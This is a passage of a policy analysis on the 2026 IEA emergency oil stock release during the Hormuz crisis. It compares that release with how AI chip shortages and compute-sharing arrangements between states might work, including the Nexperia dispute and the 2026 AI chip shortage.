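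Sharing would also have been much harder to defend in the United States, where the government would have had to ask voters in an election year to use less fuel so that companies could send it to Japan or South Korea. Americans use about 20 million barrels a day, and the country is now a net exporter. Under the treaty's formula, it would have had to cut consumption by 7 percent and pass on the 1.4 million barrels a day it saved. If the group had lost 12 percent or more of its supply, that would have risen to 2 million. Even at the lower rate, the United States would have owed other members nearly 290 million barrels between mid-March and early October, compared with the 172 million it pledged to sell from its reserve.

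### How much of the oil arrived?

By 7 October members had released about 325 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026), and some had gone beyond their pledges. That is an average of about 1.6 million barrels a day since mid-March, slightly more than in the combined sales of 2022. On 15 October the Governing Board put the total at approximately 330 million, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). Both totals are rounded, but they suggest that the pace had slowed to well under 1 million barrels a day.

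On 2 October the Group of Seven (G7), made up of the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, promised to release 100 million barrels of oil. Fortune's *After threatening to ban U.S. exports of diesel fuel* (2026) reports that Pavel Molchanov, an analyst at Raymond James, said the effect on prices had been limited because it was unclear whether this was new oil.

Most of the 100 million barrels still to come had apparently been pledged already in March. Members had pledged 426 million barrels in the March table and released about 325 million, so they still owed about 101 million. Subtracting the deliveries from the original 400 million leaves only 75 million outstanding, which could make the other 25 million look like an addition. The Board announced on 15 October that the total would exceed 400 million barrels, but 330 million delivered and 100 million to come make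 430 million, only slightly more than the March table.

EU countries likewise saw the G7 agreement as completing their March commitments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*. Euronews' *G7's 100-million-barrel pledge tied to March oil release* (2026) also linked the agreement to the unfinished release.

European Union members, which had promised about 92 million barrels in March, were well behind the rest of the group. In early October an internal EU document put their deliveries at only about half of that, according to Yang's *1亿桶大缩水*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If so, they had released about 46 million barrels, while the other members had released about 279 million of their 334 million, or 84 percent. The EU's own figure lends some support to the American government's complaint in late September that some European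 countries had released only a "fraction" of what they had pledged (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US to withdraw more oil from emergency stockpile*).

Part of the delay may come from how European countries hold their reserves. In mid-March, about 70 percent of Europe's pledged stocks belonged to companies, which could keep them even after governments lowered the required minimum. The American pledge came entirely from the government's own reserve. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Italy pledged only company stocks and reported that it had met its obligation in full, though it may have counted lowering the requirement as delivery.

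European governments also had a reason to keep their diesel. In October the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, expected no immediate supply problem but warned of a difficult winter. Governments had also been cautious with their stocks in 1979 because winter was coming.

### The threat to stop American diesel

Abnett and Hansen (2026) reported in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* that the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries and disrupted tanker traffic, and that diesel prices had reached records in many countries. Reserve crude is of limited use when the world lacks refineries to process it. Of the 426 million barrels pledged in March, 301 million were crude, including the entire American contribution. Europe pledged mainly refined products. The United States therefore wanted Europe to release more diesel, while Europe needed the United States to keep exporting it,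 because American diesel had replaced some of the supplies lost from the Gulf.

The average US diesel price reached a record $6.52 a gallon on 22 September, six weeks before the midterm elections. President Trump said several times that he was considering a ban on diesel exports and supported the idea. According to The Straits Times' *G-7 countries agree on release of diesel and oil stocks* (2026), his administration warned the EU that it could ban exports if the EU did not draw on its diesel reserves.

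In response to this threat, G7 members agreed on 2 October to release the 100 million barrels over four months, with a substantial amount of diesel in the first 20 days, and not to restrict energy exports to one another. Trump then told reporters that "we were never going to do it". Analysts at the consultancy Energy Aspects called the agreement "a political statement rather than a specific and binding commitment", and thought the large headline figure was meant to persuade Trump not to impose a ban.

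The treaty had no penalties, so the United States had improvised one, a possible ban on exports. A ban would itself have been a defection, and it would have hurt members that had delivered their oil as well as those that had not. Because the sharing system was not in force, European governments had no allocation right they could have invoked to keep American diesel coming. In this respect they were little better off than the Dutch in 1973.

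A ban might also have backfired on the United States. Refineries cannot easily make less diesel without making less petrol, so if they lost export customers and cut production, American drivers could eventually have paid more for petrol. That risk made the threat less believable, though European governments evidently took it seriously enough to negotiate. In return for dropping the threat, the United States mostly got faster delivery of oil that Europe had already promised.

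### Waiting for the others

On 7 October IEA members agreed to complete the release as soon as possible and to put diesel first "to the extent possible". According to Yang, EU officials had broadly agreed that morning that any further release should stay within the March amounts, and no EU country clearly promised extra diesel within the G7's 20 days. France and Italy were considering going further. Germany said it would take part in the releases agreed in March but did not name an amount, and Poland was willing to release oil and diesel if there was a consensus.

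A day after the meeting, an Italian official told Reuters that Italy was open to providing more oil if other European nations met their outstanding commitments, according to The News International's *Italy open to more oil stock releases contingent on European pledges* (2026). This position fits the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma, because Italy was offering to contribute as long as the others did. But if several governments take this position at once, each may wait for the rest. An agency could help break such a deadlock by publishing reliable delivery figures for each country, so that governments could see which of them were behind. The Board's October figures, as reported, were group totals, which don't show this.

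The IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, tried to get members to release more than they had pledged in March. In a letter made public on 11 October, he asked governments with unfinished pledges to release the remainder faster, starting with diesel. He also asked every member, including those that had already delivered, to consider whether more diesel was needed and to say how much they could release and when. He cited new attacks on energy infrastructure in Saudi Arabia. The Board responded on 15 October by agreeing to complete the outstanding releases promptly, "in line with national circumstances", including more than 20 million barrels of diesel as soon as possible.

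On 29 October EU energy ministers reaffirmed a commitment to speed up the release of 42.6 million barrels, nearly half of it diesel, according to Xinhua's *EU countries pledge to release 42.6 mln barrels of strategic oil reserves* (2026). They met a week after the G7's 20 days had ended. Gulf News' *European nations to release 42.6m barrels of oil* gave January 2027 as the deadline for the whole amount. The total is close to the 46 million barrels that EU members still seem to have owed from March, so it was probably not a new contribution. Euronews' *EU countries pledge 20.5mn diesel barrels as winter supply fears grow* (2026) reported that eleven countries had pledged the 20.5 million barrels of diesel. That would cover four or five days of EU diesel consumption.

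The United States meanwhile acted to help its own consumers. On 21 October, after two senators from Maine contacted the government, it offered to lend companies up to 315,000 barrels from a heating oil reserve in the north-eastern states. *Trump Admin to Tap Emergency Heating Oil Reserve* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the East Coast uses about 1.2 million barrels of such fuels a day, so the full loan would cover about six hours of use.

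### Hoarding, restraint and poorer buyers

There is less evidence of hoarding in 2026 than in 1979. According to the agency's November report, oil inventories rose by 52 million barrels in October, their first increase since June. They must therefore have fallen or stayed flat from July to September, while supply was still short of demand. Some companies or governments may still have bought more than they needed, but buyers as a whole were not making the shortage worse in those months by building up stocks.

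Members put less weight on restraining demand than in 1991, at least in their joint plan. Unlike the 1991 list of pledges, the March 2026 table counts only stocks and extra production, so it would not show whether a government had also asked its citizens to drive less. By relying on a stock release, members avoided the sharing system's compulsory cuts in consumption and its obligation to give up oil.

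In early October the White House was preparing measures that would probably have increased fuel use. It planned to let more buyers use red-dyed diesel, which is exempt from fuel tax and normally reserved for uses such as farming, and to make other tax changes to lower fuel costs. Cheaper fuel gives truckers and farmers less reason to save it, much as price controls did for American consumers in 1979. The government had an obvious political motive, because Trump's approval rating had fallen to 32 percent and only 17 percent of Americans approved of his handling of the cost of living.

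Poorer importers had fewer promises to rely on. Russia had banned diesel exports after Ukrainian drones struck its refineries, so its former customers, including Turkey and several Latin American countries, had to look elsewhere. Europe did not buy Russian diesel, but it was now competing with these countries for the same cargoes. Bidding for a cargo breaks no agreement, but poorer countries are more likely to be outbid. The G7's promise not to restrict exports applied only among its members, so it did not assure Turkey of any American diesel, even though Turkey had pledged 11.7 million barrels in March, more than Italy.

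### Did the release help?

Harris and Wolfram's method for 2022 gives a rough estimate of the effect on prices. Sales of 1.6 million barrels a day are about 1.6 percent of world supply. Without them, the oil price would have had to be 8 to 20 percent higher to reduce consumption by that much, assuming an elasticity of demand between 0.08 and 0.20. This estimate is probably too high, for the same reasons as the one for 2022.

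Such a reduction is worth having, but the release was small compared with the loss of supply. The 426 million barrels equal about three weeks of normal traffic through the strait. Even the 1.1 billion barrels of public stocks that remained in October could have replaced the 16 million barrels a day missing at the worst point for only ten weeks. In March the agency called the release a "significant and welcome buffer" but said reopening the strait mattered more. It named insurance and physical protection for ships as the main requirements.

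In response to the October promise, the price of diesel for future delivery fell, at least briefly, dropping on 2 October by about 3 percent in the United States and nearly 6 percent in Europe. Michael Lynch of the Energy Policy Research Foundation, an American research institute, thought the release in Europe could reduce the region's need for American diesel and, after a few weeks, lower the US price by 25 to 50 cents a gallon, or 4 to 8 percent of the price at the time. In late October, diesel in Europe still cost 35 percent more than before the war.

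By November the general oil shortage was easing, mainly because the Gulf was exporting more. World supply rose by 2.3 million barrels a day in October and exceeded demand for the first time since the war began. Flows through the strait were still about 40 percent below normal, and the agency remained most concerned about diesel. It expected further releases of emergency diesel to help until refineries recovered. On 19 November it warned that the longer the crisis continued, the harder it would be for energy markets to recover, according to Euronews' *Iran conflict sparks historic energy security threat, IEA warns* (2026).

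Members will also have to decide how much of the oil to replace. *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reported a warning from the US Government Accountability Office that the American Strategic Petroleum Reserve is ageing and shrinking and has no target size. Any weakness there would affect the whole group, because no other member has pledged as much oil in any coordinated release.

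## How does a shortage of AI chips differ from a shortage of oil?

When tanker traffic in the Strait of Hormuz collapsed in 2026, importers soon had to replace the missing oil or use less, because people burn oil about as fast as it arrives. An AI chip keeps working for years after delivery. If all deliveries stopped tomorrow, data centres could still do as much computing next week as they did this week. The shortage would be felt later, because computing capacity would have stopped growing.

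*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the American think tank IAPS, argues that compute resembles oil because it is scarce, concentrated, controllable and useful to both economies and armies. These similarities explain why governments might want an agreement for chips like the 1974 one for oil. But the oil-sharing system also relied on other features of oil. Members used it at a fairly steady rate and could store it in tanks for years, measure it in barrels and ship it to one another.

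### Six months without deliveries

Suppose a state has 100 units of compute. Over the next year it expects to receive 60 new units and retire 10 old ones, both at a steady pace. Deliveries then stop for six months before returning to the planned rate.

| Units of compute | Start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| With the six-month halt | 100 | 95 | 120 |
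| Shortfall against plan | 0 | 24% | 20% |

After six months the state is only 5 percent below its starting point, because it has lost only the chips it retired. But it had planned to have 125 units by then, so it is 24 percent below plan. Keeping its old chips running would reduce the gap to 20 percent, and they would probably last. The blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that more than 95 percent of the best-cooled processors in the American supercomputer Titan still worked after three years. Newer chips draw more power, however, and may be less durable.

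When oil deliveries resume, consumption can return to normal almost at once. After a chip shortage, the state in the example stays 30 units behind its plan until it obtains extra chips or until the missing ones would have been retired anyway.

The treaty's 7 percent threshold would work badly for chips because it compares supply with past consumption. Even a complete halt in chip deliveries would take more than eight months to count as an emergency, whereas it would take less than seven weeks if the threshold compared supply with planned compute. However, plans are forecasts that governments can inflate, as they apparently did with their import ceilings for 1980.

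Actual growth has been much faster than in the example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022. A state growing at that rate would expect to go from 100 units to about 182 in six months. If it had only 95 by then, it would be 48 percent below plan.

A halt that affects only some states also changes their relative positions. If a rival started with 100 units and kept receiving chips, it would have 125 after six months. The state that was cut off could still run all its existing AI services, but it would be at a disadvantage in training the most capable models. An oil importer mostly wants enough oil for its own drivers and factories. A state competing in AI may want more compute than its rivals, however much it already has, so it has a reason to refuse to share even when it is not short.

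More efficient methods would make up for part of the loss. *GLOBAL COMPUTE AND NATIONAL SECURITY* (Egan, 2025) cites research showing that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves about every eight months. After a six-month halt, the state would need about 40 percent less compute to train the same model, so it could probably do more with 95 units than it could before with 100. But its rival would benefit from most of the same improvements.

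Ordinary users might notice the shortage fairly soon too, because demand for AI services has been growing. The CNAS think-tank report *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) lists what companies do when they lack compute: they limit usage, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or offer a worse product. Most of these measures resemble demand restraint, but companies choose them without a government programme.

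### What does it cost to store a chip?

Oil changes little in storage, so a government can buy it in a quiet year and sell it in a crisis, but a stored AI chip becomes outdated. Designers typically release new AI chips every one or two years, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the computing performance a dollar buys doubles roughly every 2.5 years. At that rate, a buyer could match a stored chip's performance for 76 percent of its original price after one year and 33 percent after four.

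The rental price of an older AI chip can rise in a shortage, even after more powerful chips are released. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, released its H100 in 2022 and later introduced a more powerful generation called Blackwell. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) predicted that once Blackwell chips were widely available, running H100s in data centres short of power would become "untenable at any rental price". In early September 2026, however, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, 22 percent more than a month earlier, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $6.75 an hour.

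Later signals are mixed. On 22 November, 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported that H100 rents had risen by nearly 60 percent in a year, although tight credit may explain part of the increase. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour. But around the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. The price of a chip-hour is also harder to establish than the price of a barrel of oil. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while providers advertised it at a median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

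An old chip can therefore gain value in a shortage, as oil does. The main cost of storing it is the revenue it would have earned in use. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 in constant use brings in $24,000 a year, before its owner pays for electricity, buildings and staff. Leaving it idle for a year can mean giving up revenue equal to 70 percent of its release price, which Epoch AI gives as $34,000. The owner of a stored barrel of oil pays for the tank and gives up interest, but even at the high rates of 1980 that interest was only about 15 percent of the barrel's value per year.

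A reserve covering 90 days of expected deliveries would be about 15 units for the state in the example. If the state stored them, it would keep working with 100 units while the reserve lost value. If it installed them, it would have 115 units immediately and would still have them when deliveries stopped. So a government that fears a shortage usually does better to install extra chips than to store them, provided it has the power and buildings for them. The nearest equivalent to an oil reserve is the chips already working in data centres, because a government could move some of them to more urgent tasks in an emergency.

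This also makes hoarding harder to recognise. The IEA's stock figures eventually revealed the hoarding of 1979, but a state that bought chips early out of fear would look like any other state building data centres.

Large stockpiles of finished chips exist, but not necessarily as emergency reserves. Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because China's government had not approved large-scale imports. At the September rent of $4.56 an hour per chip, they could have earned about $66 million a day, though rents would fall if their owners offered them all at once.

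### Can one chip replace another?

Refineries cannot all process the same crude, and in 2026 importers found that crude reserves were a poor substitute for diesel. AI chips are even harder to substitute for one another. Most AI work runs on graphics processors, which can handle many kinds of task, but Google, Amazon and others have also designed their own chips. The OECD notes that these have typically been available only through each company's cloud service, which rents out computing over the internet. Nvidia's CUDA software has become the industry standard for programming AI chips, so a developer who switches to another company's chips may need to adapt its programs first.

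A processor also needs fast memory and connections to other processors. The largest training runs use many thousands of chips working closely together, so a thousand chips scattered across ten cities are a poor replacement for a thousand in one building. Running a finished model usually takes far fewer chips at a time, and older chips are often good enough.

Older AI chips could be easier to share than new ones. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip came out a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a study by Ornn, a company that sells data on chip rents, argues that models anyone can download and run will keep older chips useful for longer. If so, a state could lend older chips to a partner that needs to keep hospitals or public services running, without giving up much of its capacity for frontier training.

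The differences between chips also make it harder to say how much compute a state has. Using Epoch AI's data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Estimates of compute also depend on the type of work being measured. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while a common measure of raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Under a formula like that of 1974, negotiators would have to agree on one measure, and their choice could decide whether a state gives or receives compute.

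### How quickly can production recover?

American companies, led by Nvidia, design most AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, mainly in Taiwan, and combines the processors with memory in a step called packaging. The memory comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and from Micron in the United States. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese companies supply many of the materials. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an unsigned diagram, puts their market share at 55 percent for silicon wafers and 70 percent for photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits.

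Production of the most advanced AI chips is far more concentrated than oil production ever was. Even the Hormuz crisis left most of the world's oil supply intact, whereas a blockade of Taiwan could stop almost all new deliveries of these chips. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of global output. This figure covers much more than AI, since cars, phones and many other products also need chips.

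Buyers might have some warning of a smaller disruption. According to Epoch AI, TSMC fabricates the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. If only a fabrication plant stopped, chips already past that stage could keep reaching customers for up to four months. Buyers would have no such warning in a blockade, because packaging and shipping would stop as well.

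Oil importers could often count on producers with spare capacity, as they did in 1990. Chip factories have little spare capacity when demand is high. CNAS reports that TSMC's lines for the most advanced AI chips had been running near, and at times above, full capacity since late 2025, and that a new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Memory makers also need years to expand. A policy adopted during a shortage could therefore do little to increase production until long after most emergencies would have ended.

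In the meantime, AI companies can try to outbid other industries for existing capacity, but how much this helps depends on which part is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four large designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor production, so they could take more of it from makers of phones and computers. But they already used over 90 percent of the specialised memory and advanced packaging, which left little to take from other buyers.

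### Lending compute without moving a chip

A country that wanted to share oil with the Dutch in 1973 would have had to send it by ship or pipeline. A data centre can share computing power with a foreign user in minutes by opening an account for them. For this reason, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not necessarily show who uses it. Companies also rely on such access, and Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

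Remote access can also supply a large share of a country's compute. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

Lending access to chips is also much faster than sending them to a country that has nowhere to put them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that an AI data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, and longer in Germany. A country whose deliveries suddenly stopped might have space ready for the missing chips, but any replacements would still have to suit the building's power and cooling systems.

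In the example, the state was 30 units short after six months. A partner with 1,000 units could close that gap by lending 3 percent of its computing time. The partner would lose the work it could have done in those hours, but it would keep the chips and regain full use of them when the loan ended. A state that gives up oil under the sharing system is paid for it but does not get the same oil back.

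A donor that lends computing power through the cloud can withdraw it later, which makes lending attractive to the donor but risky for the recipient. Once a tanker has unloaded, the exporting country can't easily take the oil back, but a cloud company can close an account at any time, and its government may be able to order it to do so. The recipient would depend on the donor's goodwill for as long as it needed the compute, and it might also have to place sensitive data on foreign machines. The donor might worry that the recipient would use the machines for military work or to train a competing model. An oil exporter has similar worries, but after delivery it has less power than a cloud company to stop a use it objects to.

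### Who are the consumer states?

The latest national figures come from Epoch AI, which uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives an estimate, published on 27 October 2026, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. 何 reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

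Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. In Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, which are based on known clusters of chips, the United States had a similar share, about three-quarters, but China had 15 percent.

Many rich countries have very little AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that the European Union had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. They also found no major publicly known AI clusters in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Companies in these countries can rent compute, often from American firms. Five of those firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

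Ownership and location can also give different governments a say over the same chips. A European government can regulate a data centre on its territory, but if an American company owns the machines inside, the US government can regulate that company. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish ownership from location throughout the supply chain and warn that neither amounts to government control. An oil-sharing formula could treat domestic production as a country's own, but a formula for compute would first have to settle whether chips belong to the country where they are located or the country whose company owns them.

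The United States' position in compute partly resembles its position in oil in 1974, when it could help its allies but was also vulnerable. It is the largest user of compute and buys most of its chips from abroad. The Asset reports that American AI-related imports have tripled since 2023. A crisis in Taiwan would therefore hurt the United States too, so it has some reason to want insurance against one.

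But the United States also hosts the main chip designers and controls exports of their products, including chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The largest consumer of compute could therefore impose an embargo itself, whereas in the oil market of 1974 it feared an embargo by others. Egan notes that the US government announced limits on chip exports to most countries in January 2025 and later withdrew them. For many consumer states, American export limits may be as serious a danger as a blockade of Taiwan.

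Because of the imbalance, the United States could help by giving up only a small share of its compute. If it has 72 percent of the world's compute and the European Union has 5 percent, lending 1 percent of American compute would increase the EU's supply by about 14 percent. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different datasets. The same imbalance means the EU could lend little compute in return.

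Some smaller consumer states could offer equipment or components that chipmakers need. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers cannot replace. South Korea has little known AI compute of its own but makes much of the memory. These countries have more bargaining power than most oil importers had, although using it would reduce the supply of chips for everyone, including themselves. China also has some leverage, because it has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to Ruberry (2026) in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*.

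| Feature | Oil | AI chips | Effect on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Consumers burn it | Chips keep working for years | Easier at first, because existing services can continue |
| Main loss | Current consumption | Growth and relative position | Harder, because a state may want more than its rivals |
| Storage | Keeps for years | Idle chips age and earn nothing | Different: the installed base is the main reserve |
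| Measurement | Barrels | Depends on the chip and the task | Harder |
| New supply | Some producers may have spare capacity | New factories take years | Harder |
| Transfer | Ships and pipelines | Remote access | Easier for the donor, riskier for the recipient |
| American position | Large consumer and producer | Largest user, which also controls exports | Different: the main donor could also cut off supply |

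## How have governments behaved when chips ran short?

No group of states has yet tried to share AI chips in an emergency, but governments have faced other chip shortages since 2020. Most sought more chips for their own industries and left chipmakers to decide which customers would wait. In 2025 the Dutch and Chinese governments intervened more directly, in a dispute that itself caused a chip shortage.

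### Cars without chips, 2020-23

Early in the pandemic, makers of cars and consumer electronics expected a slump and cancelled chip orders. Demand recovered sooner than expected, but chipmakers had already given the capacity to other customers. Nearly finished cars stood in factories because they lacked parts worth a few dollars. CNAS cites a September 2021 forecast that the shortage would cost the car industry $210 billion in revenue that year.

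In January 2021 Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart asking for help getting more car chips, and the United States and Japan made similar requests. TSMC later announced that it would make 60 percent more microcontrollers, a type of chip that cars use in large numbers, than in 2020. Its factories were busy, so it probably took some of this capacity from other customers. Each government was asking on behalf of its own country's factories, and a success for one could mean a longer wait for another. Governments had approached oil producers individually in much the same way in the winter of 1973-74.

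In September 2021 the American Commerce Department also asked chip producers and users around the world for figures on stocks, orders and sales. Answering was voluntary, but the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that she could compel companies that refused. TSMC answered but withheld details about individual customers. The department reported in January 2022 that the median chip user held less than five days' stock of important chips, down from 40 days in 2019. These figures were useful, whereas the OECD had got little from its questionnaire in the 1973 oil crisis, but a single government had obtained them by putting pressure on companies, many of them foreign.

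Chip buyers made the shortage look larger than it was. According to CNAS, they double-booked, ordering extra chips to be sure of getting enough. This could be cheaper than hoarding oil was in 1979, because a buyer who later cancelled the extra order had nothing to store and perhaps nothing to pay. Chipmakers expanded to fill the orders, then had idle factories and heavy losses when real demand turned out to be lower.

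Governments also offered subsidies. The US Congress approved about $52 billion for the chip industry in July 2022, and the European Union's *Chips Act* (2023) followed. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal to replace that law, counts more than €52 billion in public and private commitments to European production facilities. New factories take years to build, so this money did little for carmakers that were short of chips in 2021. It may make later shortages milder. But governments were competing for the same factories, and CNAS warns that without joint planning they will all pay to fix the same bottlenecks and neglect less visible inputs.

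### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics. According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), Nexperia produces silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, but before the dispute over control of the company, about 70 percent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, that assembles and tests chips.

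On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no government had used since 1952. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he did so because Nexperia's chief executive had improperly moved assets, money and technology to a foreign entity, and Europe might lose access to the company's products in an emergency. The order allowed the state to block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued, as Euronews (2025) explained, though many news reports wrongly called it a seizure. A Dutch court separately suspended the chief executive and placed almost all of the company's shares with a trustee.

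The United States was also involved. It had put Wingtech on its export-control list in 2024, and in September 2025 it extended the restrictions to subsidiaries such as Nexperia. The Associated Press (2025) reported that American officials had told the Dutch government that the chief executive should be removed. The Dutch government said it was trying to win an exemption for Nexperia from the American rule.

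China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The chips were cheap, but each modern car contains hundreds of electronic control units that use them. On 16 October European carmakers warned that production could stop, and industry groups in Germany, Japan and the United States gave similar warnings. Some of them predicted severe effects within two to four weeks, according to Caixin Global's *China Netherlands tussle over Nexperia threatens global auto supply chain* (2025). By 29 October the European carmakers' association expected stoppages within days. Transport Topics (2025) reported that Mercedes-Benz had enough chips for the short term. But Honda had to shut a factory, according to Daily Sabah's *Netherlands suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*.

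Chip deliveries resumed after two sets of negotiations. In a trade deal with the United States, China promised to let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume deliveries. The Dutch government promised to lift its emergency measures if China released the chips, according to *China to resume Nexperia chip exports as conflict cools* (van Gerven, 2025). On 19 November Karremans suspended the order and called the Chinese measures "a show of goodwill". The Dutch had intervened to protect Europe's supply in an emergency, but China's response interrupted that supply within weeks.

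Other European governments had little influence on the outcome, although their carmakers were among the most exposed. They had no claim on chips held elsewhere, and no partner had promised to help. The Dutch were in a similar position in 1973, but this time a rival importer, the United States, obtained a promise from China that also benefited the Europeans.

The companies have still not settled the dispute. China's commerce ministry called the suspension only a "first step" and the Dutch court ruling a key obstacle, according to Newsday. In July 2026 the two governments agreed that the companies should resolve the matter through talks, according to the ministry (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). The companies have gone to court instead. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan, or about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and others (Zhang, 2026, *Wingtech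 seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

Nexperia has split in two. Its Chinese unit cannot get wafers from the European factories, and the Dutch headquarters cannot use the plants in China. Yicai Global reports that the Chinese unit has found domestic wafers and expects its three main product lines to have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026. An oil importer can go back to its old supplier when an embargo ends, but chip companies that have spent a year qualifying new suppliers may not want to. A short political dispute can therefore divide a chip supply chain permanently.

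### The AI chip shortage of 2026

Buyers who exaggerated their needs in 2021 helped to cause the current shortage. Chipmakers lost money after the double-booking, so they were slow to trust new orders. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though spending on AI had surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, admitted that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI was real. Better information about demand might have persuaded chipmakers to build sooner, though hardly anyone foresaw how fast AI companies would grow. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026.

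In November 2025 Wei put demand for TSMC's most advanced capacity at about three times what the company could produce. Buyers may again have exaggerated how much they wanted, but other evidence also points to a serious shortage. CNAS cites reports that TSMC refused to give more capacity to Nvidia and to Broadcom, which designs chips for Google. Analysts lowered their forecast of Google's 2026 AI chip production from four million to three million. Some types of ordinary computer memory became more than seven times as expensive in 2025, because memory makers were using more of their factories for AI. The specialised memory in AI chips takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as the ordinary kind.

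Production of AI compute was still growing more than threefold a year during the shortage. AI companies could not get as many chips as they wanted, but they had far more than a year earlier. A trigger like the one in the 1974 treaty, which required a fall in supply, would therefore not have been met.

The Hormuz crisis cannot have caused the chip shortage, because TSMC's most advanced lines were already full in late 2025, months before the war. It could have made the shortage worse, since chip factories need helium, much of which comes from Qatar, and Taiwan generates much of its electricity from imported gas. But in May, almost ten weeks after the fighting began, CNAS attributed the shortage to a lack of factory capacity and did not list helium or Taiwanese electricity among the constraints. An analysis from May cannot rule out disruptions later in the year.

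### Who got the chips?

Chipmakers and their largest customers mostly decided among themselves who got chips. Long-term contracts tied up much of the capacity, so newcomers sometimes could not buy it at any price. TSMC also reserved capacity for customers with a long record of reliable orders, such as Apple, even when AI companies would have paid more. Phone and computer makers with weaker contracts lost out, and analysts expected personal computer sales to shrink by 11 percent and smartphone sales by 13 percent in 2026.

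In 1973-74 the oil companies spread the loss of oil roughly in proportion to each country's consumption, because they sold to the public in all the countries concerned and feared their governments' anger. Chipmakers had no similar reason to treat countries equally, since a few American firms place most of the orders for AI chips. University researchers had the least bargaining power. CNAS calculates that for every dollar the US government gave its computing programme for researchers in 2026, large companies were investing about $23,000 in AI.

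In March 2026, regulatory uncertainty was holding up sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese buyers. Nvidia then quickly moved capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and other American firms had confirmed orders. It could do this because the chips had not yet been made. A government that wanted to help an ally in a shortage might find it easier to reassign places in the production queue than to take finished chips from their owners.

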